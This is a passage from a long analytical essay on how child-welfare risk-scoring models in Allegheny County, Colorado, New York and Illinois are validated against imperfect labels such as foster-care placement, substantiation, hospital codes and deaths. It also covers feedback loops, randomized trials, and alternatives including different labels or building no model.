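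Poverty could make a score look valid even if the score had nothing to do with maltreatment. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 children, half are poor. Whatever their parents do, 12% of the poor children and 4% of the others have an injury. A model flags 100 of the poor children and 25 of the others. On average, 13 of the 125 flagged children will have an injury, compared with 67 of the other 875. The odds ratio is 1.40, almost the same as the 1.41 for Black children in the Version 2 test. Poverty would need to triple the injury rate to have this effect, which is a strong assumption. Checking the scores against cancer would not reveal the problem unless poverty also made childhood cancer more common.

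The Hello Baby results give a rough idea of how much poverty matters. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared their model with two simple rules, one that picked 2,719 Medicaid-eligible families at random and one that picked every baby whose mother was 19 or younger. Children picked by these rules were 2.8 to 3.3 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die, while children in the model's top 5% were 5.5 times as likely. They conclude that the model is far better at finding endangered children.

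But the random draw left more than 11,000 Medicaid-eligible children in the comparison group, which understates the role of poverty. A ratio of 2.8 implies about 4.5 deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 Medicaid-eligible children and 0.7 per 1,000 others, and a ratio of 3.3 implies a wider gap. The rate in the model's top 5% was about 8 per 1,000, so these children faced one and a half to two times the risk of Medicaid-eligible children in general. The score does capture some risk that poverty doesn't, but probably much less than the ratio of 5.5 suggests. The estimate is rough because a random group of that size would include only about a dozen deaths or near-deaths. A better test would compare high-scored and low-scored children within the same income group.

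An auditor also has to check whether the injury came before or after the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues counted hospital visits for Version 2 in four ways, two of which included visits from before the report. Including earlier visits can make a model appear to have predicted something that had already happened. For example, a doctor might treat a girl's broken arm in 2011 and call the hotline. Two more reports add to her file, and by 2013 she scores 20. An analysis that pairs her highest score with any injury on record would count her as a success for the model, although the injury helped produce the score. The soundest of the four methods picks one report at random for each child and counts only later injuries, because a screener also has to judge one report without knowing what comes next. The odds ratios in the table count only visits after the report.

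The agency's response to a report can also affect the result. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) object that the agency would probably intervene with families it considered high-risk, which confounds the link between scores and hospital visits. If caseworkers prevented some injuries, the hospital figures understate how much danger a high score indicates. They overstate it if caseworkers or foster parents took children to hospital with injuries that their parents would have treated at home.

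### Hospital codes are judgements too

A hospital is independent of the child-protection agency, but its staff still have to decide whether an injury was caused by abuse. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012) studied about 260,000 English hospital admissions of children under five with fractures or head or neck injuries. Of these admissions, 3.2% had a maltreatment-related code. They treat these codes as a sign of doctors' concern, not a definite diagnosis.

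Hospital codes miss some of the abuse that doctors identify. *Is early detection of abused children possible?*, a systematic review, describes a check at Yale-New Haven Children's Hospital, where a specialist had identified 43 cases of abuse. Hospital staff coded four of them as accidents and two as injuries of undetermined cause, and gave another four no injury code. The codes missed 10 of the 43 cases, or nearly a quarter, but none of the injuries that the specialist considered innocent had an abuse code. The check can't count children whose abuse the specialist also missed.

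Missed cases distort the test little if doctors miss the same share of them at every score, because the ratio of recorded abuse rates between high-scored and low-scored children stays the same. The test becomes misleading if doctors are quicker to suspect abuse in the kinds of family that the model scores highly, such as those with a known history of agency involvement.

Medical records can also directly reflect the agency's decisions. *An external validation of coding for childhood maltreatment* tested lists of codes in routine medical records and found that the main list identified 43% to 54% of known cases. Without the codes for child-protection involvement, it identified only 19% to 31%. An auditor who used the full list would partly be comparing the agency's decisions with doctors' records of those same decisions.

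A child's race may affect whether doctors suspect abuse. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a national American database of children hospitalized after an injury. Black children had 75% higher odds than white children of receiving a code for suspected abuse, but 10% higher odds after adjustment for age, income, insurance, severity of injury and other factors. For Hispanic children, the odds went from 11% higher than for white children to 29% lower. Most of the raw gap for Black children is therefore associated with other differences between the groups. But if doctors suspect poor families too readily, adjusting for income and insurance would hide part of the bias.

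Differences in testing may matter more than differences in coding. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* summarizes a study of children with brain injuries at 39 hospitals. Doctors ordered skeletal surveys (sets of X-rays that can reveal hidden fractures) for 84% of Black infants and 67.8% of white infants. If hidden fractures were equally common in both groups and doctors could not tell in advance who had them, they would find them about 24% more often in Black infants because of this difference alone.

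In another study, doctors at 18 sites were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority patients with head injuries for abuse. *Health Inequities in Pediatric Trauma* adds that the significant disparities occurred at only two sites, almost entirely among patients with a low risk of abuse. Hospitals evidently differ a lot, and nearly all of Allegheny's injury evidence comes from one hospital, so its doctors' habits matter more to the result than any national average.

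Counting all injuries avoids relying on a doctor's judgement about abuse, but it includes accidents such as bicycle falls. An auditor should therefore report both injuries coded as abuse and injuries of all kinds. If children with high scores have more injuries coded as abuse but no more injuries overall, biased suspicion is a likely explanation. In Allegheny County, children with high scores had more of both.

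### When imperfect measures agree

The developers have a good reply to many of these objections. Mathematica argues that the San Diego findings validate the model and also suggest that maltreatment injuries in hospital records are a credible sign of harm. Placement records and hospital codes both contain errors, but if judges and doctors make mistakes for different reasons, their records should agree only weakly unless both reflect real harm.

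The strength of this evidence depends on whether the two records' errors are separate. A doctor who suspects abuse may enter an abuse code and also call the hotline, and the call may lead to a removal. If the doctor was wrong, the hospital code and the placement label are both false, and they agree because the same mistake led to both. A homicide on a death certificate is much less likely to share its errors with a placement record, so the 19 deaths in Los Angeles are valuable evidence despite their small number.

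Together, the studies give strong evidence that these models predict more than agency behaviour. Children with high scores die more often in two countries and under two different training labels, which would be hard to explain if the scores contained no information about danger. Poverty could explain a good part of the link, but probably not all of it, since the Hello Baby scores seem to identify extra danger even among poor families.

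Evaluations such as *Better Together?* also use hospital records to avoid depending on the agency. *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial* describes a study of nurse home visits in South Carolina that counts major injuries, suspected abuse and deaths. The researchers prefer these measures to counts of investigations because the visiting nurses are legally required to report suspicions.

Outcome cross-validation can also help a developer choose between labels, as it did when Allegheny County dropped re-referral as a label. A fair comparison requires training the models on the same children and testing them on the same later injuries. The New Zealand study scored every newborn in the country, while the main Allegheny studies scored children who had already been reported, so their results cannot show whether substantiation or placement is the better label.

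## Judging a tool in use without reusing its own label

Tests that compare the tool's predictions with injuries and deaths use scores calculated for past reports, so they can't show whether a county protects children better once its screeners see the scores. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare decisions made with and without the tool and judge which were better. Placement is the easiest measure to use because the agency already records it, but a tool that has learned to predict placement tends to do well on any test that counts placements.

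### Before and after the Allegheny tool

In the 2026 version of their study, Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 GPS referrals to Allegheny County from January 2010 to September 2019. The tool launched in August 2016. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed at least one white child and no Black children. Before the launch, the county's screen-in rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black referrals than for white ones. After the launch, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, callers and children, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterward.

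The racial gap fell most among referrals scored 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65%. The high-risk protocol sends most of these referrals to an investigation by default, which leaves less to the screener's discretion. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the gap among high-scored referrals stayed lower. Among the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls in each period, racial gaps also varied much less from one screener to another after the launch.

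The effect on removals is less certain. Black referrals had been 3.7 points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months, and this gap fell by 1.9 points after the launch. Another county policy could have caused the fall, so the researchers used CPS referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, as a comparison. The gap fell by 1.7 points more among GPS referrals than among CPS referrals, where it barely changed. With a standard error of 0.9 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3.5 points to roughly zero.

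Researchers can tell without measuring harm whether a county's decisions about Black and white families have become more alike. But a county could narrow the gap by investigating more white families for no good reason or by ignoring more Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also ask whether the decisions became more accurate, and to answer that they have to rely on the agency's own records.

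### Errors defined by the agency's decisions

A referral counts as a false negative when the county screens it out and a child on it enters foster care within six months. An investigation counts as a false positive under one definition if no placement follows within six months, and under another if no allegation is substantiated. All three kinds of error became less common after the tool launched.

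| Errors per 1,000 GPS referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Screened out, then a placement** | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| **Investigated, no placement** | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| **Investigated, nothing substantiated** | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

The researchers emphasize that false negatives fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones. They take this as a sign that the tool added mostly white high-risk referrals to the investigations. But in absolute terms, the falls were almost identical, at 3.3 and 3.2 per 1,000.

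These definitions carry over the label's errors. If the county screens out the report about the hungry boy in Pittsburgh and no court removes him, the evaluation counts the decision as correct, even if he stays hungry. An investigation that gets his family enough help to avoid a removal counts as a false positive under the placement definition. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and add the substantiation measure partly because of it.

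A tool trained on placement can also reduce errors measured against placement without finding any more harmed children. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports, each about one child, with 200 from families with long agency files and 800 from other families. In each group, one child in ten is harmed, but courts will remove 20 of the 200 children and only 8 of the 800, whether or not the county investigates the current report. Without the tool, the county investigates half of each group. With the tool, it investigates all 200 families with long files and 300 of the others.

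| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigations** | 500 | 500 |
| **Screened out, then a placement** | 14 | 5 |
| **Investigated, no placement** | 486 | 477 |
| **Harmed children investigated** | 50 | 50 |

Both error counts improve, but the county reaches exactly as many harmed children as before. In a note, Rittenhouse and colleagues say their measure assumes that courts remove only children who are truly victims of maltreatment. They accept that this may not always hold but argue that the tool is unlikely to change how often courts make mistakes. But in the invented county, the measure is misleading even though the courts' behaviour never changes.

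In the real county, high scores are associated with more injuries, so some of the improvement probably reflects real danger. The table can't show how much, and it compares the two periods without adjusting for changes in the kinds of calls the county received.

Substantiation is not a reliable check either, because its meaning is unclear for GPS referrals. Among CPS referrals, the share of investigations with nothing substantiated rose from 79% to 88% for white referrals and from 76% to 87% for Black ones. The researchers find this reassuring, because a general trend towards fewer false positives would have affected CPS referrals too. But it also means the substantiation rate fell by almost half in a group where the tool played no part in screening. A measure that can change this much for other reasons is weak evidence about the tool.

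The county investigated more families with referral scores of 18 to 20, so false negatives in that group fell but placement-based false positives rose. Whether the extra investigations were worthwhile depends on what they did for the children. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above and just below the threshold for a default investigation, who should be nearly identical in other ways. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months, which the paper attributes to the investigation itself and not to removals. This is better evidence of benefit than any count of placements, but it concerns the effect of investigating children near the threshold, so it doesn't show that placement is the right label for ranking them.

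Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan developed the tool and are two of the three researchers in the before-and-after study. They disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data-analytics consulting company. These ties could have influenced how the study defined error, although the researchers report their definitions and the less favourable results openly.

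### A trial that used hospital records

*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, avoids using the agency's records for its main results. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and the team could look up a placement score from 1 to 20 for only one of them. Children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

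The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills matched the children with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. They left out the first 30 days after each child entered the trial, because an investigator might send a child to a doctor with an old injury.

The 21% fall in injuries is a reduction of 0.034 hospital visits per child, from an average of 0.166 in the control group. The published interval, which appears to be a 90% interval, runs from 0.003 to 0.065 fewer visits, or a reduction of 2% to 39%. The more usual 95% interval would run from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase, so the injury result on its own could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

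The main outcome is a broader "harm index" that combines six counts:

- emergency, urgent or trauma visits
- visits with an injury
- emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented
- visits related to drugs or alcohol
- visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment
- visits for assault or self-harm

Grimon and Mills rescale each of the six counts to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the control group, then average them and rescale the result in the same way. This gives rare events such as maltreatment diagnoses the same weight as common ones. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the rest.

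The researchers had registered the six counts before the trial but not the method of combining them. Other methods give similar results, though a plain count of visits in any of the six categories has a p-value of 0.10. All six counts fell, but the 16% fall in maltreatment diagnoses was far from statistically significant. In the most striking result, children in the worst 1% on the index were 60% less common when teams had the score, but that comparison was not registered either.

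It seems unlikely that hospital visits were fewer because families were avoiding doctors. The share of children with any hospital visit was about the same in both groups, and visits for less urgent problems did not fall. The evidence for a benefit is therefore fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A county that judged the tool only by removals and re-referrals would have missed the benefit that appeared in the hospital data. About 61% of children in the control group were re-referred and 3.5% were removed. Access to the score did not detectably change either figure, though the trial was too small to reliably detect even a 15% change in removals. Re-referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%. Both changes could be due to chance, but Grimon and Mills suggest that police reports may be a more reliable sign of harm.

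Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but they had close links with its developers. They thank Vaithianathan and her research centre for "indispensable support", and the study is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, but its coding error disrupted part of the randomization. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children whose original assignment the software had overwritten. The remaining groups were well balanced on the characteristics checked. Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the study, and the hospital data came from the state's hospital association.

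### Why fewer injuries do not validate the label

The fall in injuries did not come from the tool directing investigators to children with high scores, so it isn't evidence that placement is a useful label. Teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, and they did not investigate high-scored children noticeably more often than low-scored ones in either group.

Teams with access to the score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they screened out were later 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index than those screened out by teams without it, a difference statistically significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children screened in by teams with the score, compared with 6% for the other teams. The investigators did not have the tool, so knowing the score is unlikely to explain why they found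 more injuries.

The teams' notes suggest how this might have happened. When teams could see the score, they were 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The score summarizes the family's history but uses nothing from the current report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together old records and let them focus on what had changed. Consistent with this, the benefit was concentrated in cases where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion was long.

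Suppose a team discusses two girls who both score 15. One girl's file is full of old reports about her father, who moved out three years ago, and the caller is worried about missed homework. The other girl's mother has recently started drinking again. The high scores may prompt the team to ask why each is high and whether the reason still applies. If the team then investigates only the second family, the tool has helped even though both girls had the same predicted chance of removal.

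A score trained on a different label might have prompted the same discussion, and so might a one-page summary of the family's history with no score. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out a benefit from simply seeing a number, whatever its value. To test whether the label matters, a county would have to randomize it, for example by showing some teams a score trained on placement, others a score trained on injuries, and others only a summary of the file. If all three groups did equally well, the choice of label would matter little to this use of the tool.

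### How the score might have done on its own

The trial had no group in which the software decided alone. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids one for others, whatever the family's score. Grimon and Mills instead estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Where workers in the control group made the same decision as this rule, the outcome is already in the data. Where workers investigated a child whom the rule would have screened out, the researchers assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption favours the software. Where workers screened out a child whom the rule would have investigated, the researchers subtract an assumed benefit from the child's harm index. If the index was 1.2 and the assumed benefit is 0.5, the estimate is 0.7. The estimate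 can't go below the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits.

Workers with the tool did slightly better than this favourable version of the software unless investigations were assumed to have very large benefits. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract states more firmly that people with the tool "would outperform algorithmic automation". A safer conclusion is that automation showed no clear advantage even under generous assumptions. Automation would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, without a visibly greater reduction in harm.

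One comparison does support the score as a sign of danger. Among screened-out children who scored 20, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no access to the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers without the tool had apparently been missing some children in serious trouble. Teams with access still screened out many children who scored 20, but these children were mostly no worse off than average.

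### What workers do with a score

Other research finds that workers use scores selectively. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe work by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), who found that Allegheny's screeners moved closer to the tool's scores after the launch. When a technical fault produced some wrong scores, the screeners were less likely to follow those. They evidently had other information that let them notice when a score didn't fit. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with what the tool would have done alone and concluded that the workers reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to run without people.

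*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, another Colorado county, where teams discussed 207 referrals. The teams could see a placement score for a random subset of the referrals. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the difference to the tool giving too much weight to old records and lacking information about the current situation. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, but they also found no principled resistance to the tool.

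This seems hard to reconcile with a 21% fall in injuries in a similar Colorado county. Part of the explanation may be that it's possible to tell from a transcript when a score changed a team's mind, but not when it led the team to ask better questions. The Douglas County recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when workers were still getting used to it.

Unplanned software constraints can provide further evidence. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a technical constraint in a large county's case-management system that affected whether screeners had access to the score. Such a constraint can stand in for a randomized trial if it is unrelated to how serious the reports are. If access depended on the time of day, for instance, an evaluator would have to check that morning and afternoon calls were otherwise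 alike, since teachers and neighbours may call at different hours.

### When the tool changes its own label

A tool in use can alter the records that developers will later use to test or retrain it. In Allegheny County, the score affects which families get an investigator, even though the investigators don't see it. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that investigators work in regional offices, with little chance to talk to the screeners. The fall in the removal gap, if it is real, is an example of the score's effect, since the researchers attribute it to a change in which families the county investigates.

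The county's placement rates from 2010 to 2014 were 13% for screened-in children and 5% for screened-out ones, which suggests how large this effect could be. If the county investigates 500 of 1,000 children from one kind of family, courts place on average 65 of those 500 and 25 of the rest, or 90 in all. If a tool raises the number of investigations to 800 and the same rates apply, courts place 114. The label now records 27% more placements, although nothing has changed in the children's homes. This is probably an overestimate, because screeners had been choosing the more serious cases to investigate.

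Training only on investigated children, as Allegheny's developers did for Version 2, prevents this error but allows another. Suppose the 300 extra children are milder cases, and courts place only 5% of them even after an investigation. That makes 80 placements among 800 investigated children, and the recorded rate falls from 13% to 10%. The next version of the model would then predict lower risk for these families, even though they had not become safer.

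Neither problem has had much chance to affect the labels so far. The Allegheny model in use in 2021 and the Colorado model in the trial both learned from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, before the tools existed. The risk arises when developers retrain on newer records. A county can prepare by recording the score each screener saw and whether a default applied, so developers can later identify the investigations the tool prompted.

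A tool can influence its own later scores through its predictors, even if it is never retrained. The threshold study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations make parents more likely to go to jail, probably because they uncover crimes in the home. The tool that the ACLU audited had a permanent flag for jail, so a score of 18 could lead to an investigation, the investigation to a night in jail, and the jail record to a higher score the next time someone called about the family. The parent's crime may be a real sign of danger, but a family with a score of 17 and a parent who had committed the same crime would be less likely to get the flag.

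Feedback is more likely when the people who create the label see the score. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared over a million investigations in 121 counties before and after agencies adopted tools for use during investigations. The most common tool predicts whether an agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. It flags children whose predicted risk is above 50%, which usually leads caseworkers and a supervisor to review the file again. After adoption, confirmations fell by about 1% overall but rose among high-risk children.

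The second review may have uncovered maltreatment that investigators would otherwise have missed, or the flag may have made them more willing to confirm maltreatment. Confirmations would rise in either case, so counting them can't settle the question. The tools did not reduce later confirmations, which is disappointing if confirmations reflect harm but hard to interpret if the flag also influences them.

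A second randomized trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a similar change in placements. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records for some of the children. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. If a county then tested such a score against placements, the score would look more accurate than it did before anyone used it. New maltreatment referrals also fell, which suggests that the extra attention helped. But some of the fall could have occurred even if the placements were unnecessary, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might have reported.

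## Choosing a different label, or no model

A developer who doubts a label can replace it, combine it with others, or keep it and use the scores for something less intrusive. An agency can also decide not to build a model. The clearest evidence that replacing a label makes a difference comes from American health care.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give seriously ill people extra nursing and care coordination. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that predicted each patient's care costs for the following year without using race as an input. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' later costs and with their health, as measured by diagnoses,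 blood tests and blood-pressure readings.

The software looked fair when judged by its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated how ill they were.

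To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same data, each with a different label, but the share changed less.

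| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays** | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Number of active chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors using their own judgement had corrected much less of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, whereas a group of the same size with the worst predicted health would have been 29.2% Black.

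This solution is hard to copy in child protection. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the labels against blood tests, but no test measures how much neglect a child has suffered. A developer who wants a label closer to harm has to use either very rare events or another institution's decisions.

### Deaths and serious injuries

A child's death is plainly harm, and the agency does not decide whether it happens. But deaths and severe injuries are rare. Suppose that 1 child in 1,000 suffers such an outcome, and a model has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of these children) and 90% specificity (it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged). Among 100,000 children, it flags 90 of the 100 who suffer the outcome and 9,990 of the 99,900 who do not, or 111 false alarms for each correct flag. A flagged child's risk is about nine times the average, so the flag is informative, but more than 99% of flagged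 children will not suffer the outcome. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

When an outcome is rare, a model also has few examples to learn from. In the Hello Baby data that Vaithianathan and colleagues used, removals were ten times as common as deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment.

Illinois tried a label of this kind with Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects that compared current cases with past deaths and severe maltreatment. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes a Chicago Tribune investigation, which found that the tool gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury within two years, including 369 with a probability of 100%. If these probabilities had been accurate, at least about 3,700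 of the children would have died or been seriously injured.

Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child matched the past cases, not how likely the child was to die, and that the wording on the state's portal had been confusing. The two can differ greatly when the outcome is rare. If the invented model were tested on equal numbers of harmed and unharmed children, 90% of those it flagged would be harmed, but in the full population, less than 1% would be.

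The state dropped the tool in December 2017. The Chronicle of Social Change, a child-welfare news site, gives three reasons: caseworkers had too many alerts, a former director had awarded the contract without competitive bidding, and several children who died had not received high scores. One of those children was 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, who died after at least ten investigations. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's new director told the Tribune the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much".

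A few missed deaths do not prove this, since even the model in the example misses one harmed child in ten. Illinois would have needed to calculate what share of all deaths and severe injuries occurred among high-scored children, as researchers did for homicides in Los Angeles. Eckerd also blamed errors in the state's data. After dropping the tool, the state considered changing the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations, and planned to improve how it linked investigations. The model may therefore have lacked important parts of some families' histories, and changing the label would not have solved that problem.

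### Abuse findings and diagnosis codes

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a model to predict "severe harm" since May 2018. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) defines this as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The label is therefore still an investigator's finding, even though the phrase suggests broken bones or deaths. ACS has retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022, and many of their findings probably followed the lower standard of proof that New York used until recently.

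Investigators can easily mistake poverty for neglect, and restricting the label to abuse keeps those mistakes out of it. But the restriction also excludes most reports. In August 2026, the news site Defector reported that 75% of ACS cases in 2023 had alleged only neglect. In New York, the hungry boy would count as a negative even if an investigator substantiated the neglect.

ACS uses the model only to choose which investigations get an extra quality review, which it can give to about 3,000 of its 50,000 investigations a year. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes an internal audit, obtained by a news outlet, which found that the model's predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the model identified past cases of harm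 better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who used drugs. When an outcome is rare, a model can improve on earlier criteria even if most of its predictions of that outcome are wrong.

A review can still lead to more interviews with a family and its contacts. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect cases and that an experiment was not feasible. This is hard to accept, because the agency already ranks its investigations and reviews only those above a cut-off. It could compare families just above and below that cut-off, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did in Allegheny County.

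A developer could instead use doctors' findings as the label. Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, trained a model on insurance claims from New York State. They used as the label a child's first diagnosis code for suspected or confirmed abuse or neglect before age ten. The sample contained 13,429 children with such a code and 37,086 similar children without one.

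The model had an AUC of 62%, well below the 76% that Allegheny's tool reached for placement. Its published sensitivity of 98.5% and specificity of 9.5% would mean that it flags nearly every child, including nine in ten of those without a code. But those figures would give an accuracy of about 33%, not the published 74.8%. Swapping them gives exactly 74.8%, so the model probably flags very few children and misses about nine in ten of those with a code, the opposite of what the paper's title says. Either way, it would be little help to a doctor. Predicting "no code" for every child in the sample would be right 73.4% of the time.

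The label may still be useful despite the weak result. Children with a code were three times as likely to die within five years as those without one, although only 69 children in the sample died. Pac and colleagues argue that the label is plausibly less biased than reports to an agency, because parents choose to seek medical care. However, these codes have the same weaknesses as the hospital codes used to test scores, and children who see more doctors have more chances of receiving one. The numbers of claims and providers were among the strongest predictors, which could reflect poor health, closer observation or both.

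### Combining several labels

If every available label is flawed, a developer can combine two whose errors have different causes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reported children suffer harm. Courts remove 40 of the harmed children and 18 of the other 900, while hospitals record suspicious injuries for 30 of the harmed children and 27 of the others. If the errors in the two records are unrelated, counting a child as harmed when either record flags them would identify about 58 of the harmed children and mislabel about 44 others. Requiring both records to flag the child would identify only about 12 of the harmed children but mislabel, on average, fewer than one other.

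| A child gets a positive label for | Harmed children | Unharmed children | Correct positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Placement** | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| **Suspicious injury** | 30 | 27 | 53% |
| **Either one** | 58 | 44 | 57% |
| **Both** | 12 | 0.5 | 96% |

Labeling a child as harmed when either record is present finds more of the harmed children but adds many mistakes. Requiring both records produces very few mistakes but leaves few examples to learn from. That accuracy is lost if the same mistakes appear in both records. If doctors' mistaken suspicions had led to all 18 mistaken removals, only 12 of the 30 children with both records would have been harmed.

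A developer can also average several outcomes into an index, as the health-care manufacturer did with health and cost. Someone then has to decide how many hospital visits count as much as one removal, a value judgment that can't be derived from the data. Training a separate model for each outcome avoids this decision, as long as screeners can see which outcome each score predicts, which they could not in Version 1 of Allegheny's tool.

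### Offering help instead of an investigation

Another option is to keep an imperfect label but reduce the harm from mistakes. Hello Baby, which began as a pilot in September 2020, uses its removal scores to decide which families to offer the most intensive support. Mothers can opt out of the scoring by returning a postcard they receive at the hospital. The county runs the model six weeks after the birth, community organisations contact the families, and nobody has to enrol.

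Courts later removed about 20% of the children in the top 5% of scores, so the other 80% count as false positives. At a hotline, errors like these could send investigators to families who do not need them, but in Hello Baby they lead to an offer of help. Vaithianathan and colleagues consider such errors unlikely to harm families, though the errors may use up places that other families need.

This is a good argument if parents feel free to refuse. Defector interviewed a New York mother who agreed to preventive services because she feared that refusing might lead ACS to take her daughter. She then had frequent unannounced visits. She was in a different programme, but parents in Pittsburgh also know that the county can investigate them. Holland and colleagues also found that home visits may increase reports about young children. A county that runs such a programme should keep the scores and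 the refusals away from its hotline staff.

The benefits are also uncertain. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimate that using the model to choose families could be seven times as cost-effective as choosing them by poverty, but only if the services work for families at extremely high risk. They say the next step is to evaluate the programme. The families most likely to lose a child may not be the ones a support worker can help most.

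Sometimes a developer can match the label to the help being offered. ACS has 100 housing vouchers for families in its prevention services, and another of its models predicts which families will apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within a year. This label also depends on an official's decision, but it reflects the need for housing much more closely than a removal would. Defector objects that ranking families in this way obscures the political choice to fund so few vouchers. The objection is fair, although the city would have to ration 100 vouchers somehow even without a model.

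### The case for building no model

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that most such projects should not go ahead. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future event in someone's life and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They studied eight applications, including the Allegheny tool, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each.

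Two of the flaws also arose in Allegheny County: the recorded outcome differs from what people care about, and a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because the umbrella does not affect the rain. An investigation can affect the child, so a prediction alone is not enough to decide whether to investigate. The other flaws are training data that do not match later cases, limits on how well people's lives can be predicted, unequal performance between groups, the difficulty of contesting a score, and people's incentives to game it.

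Developers can reduce some of these problems, but the critics' case is stronger when the problems are considered together. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences using a model that predicts accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. Child-protection developers face the same choice between a rare outcome that is clearly harm and a common one that depends on officials' decisions.

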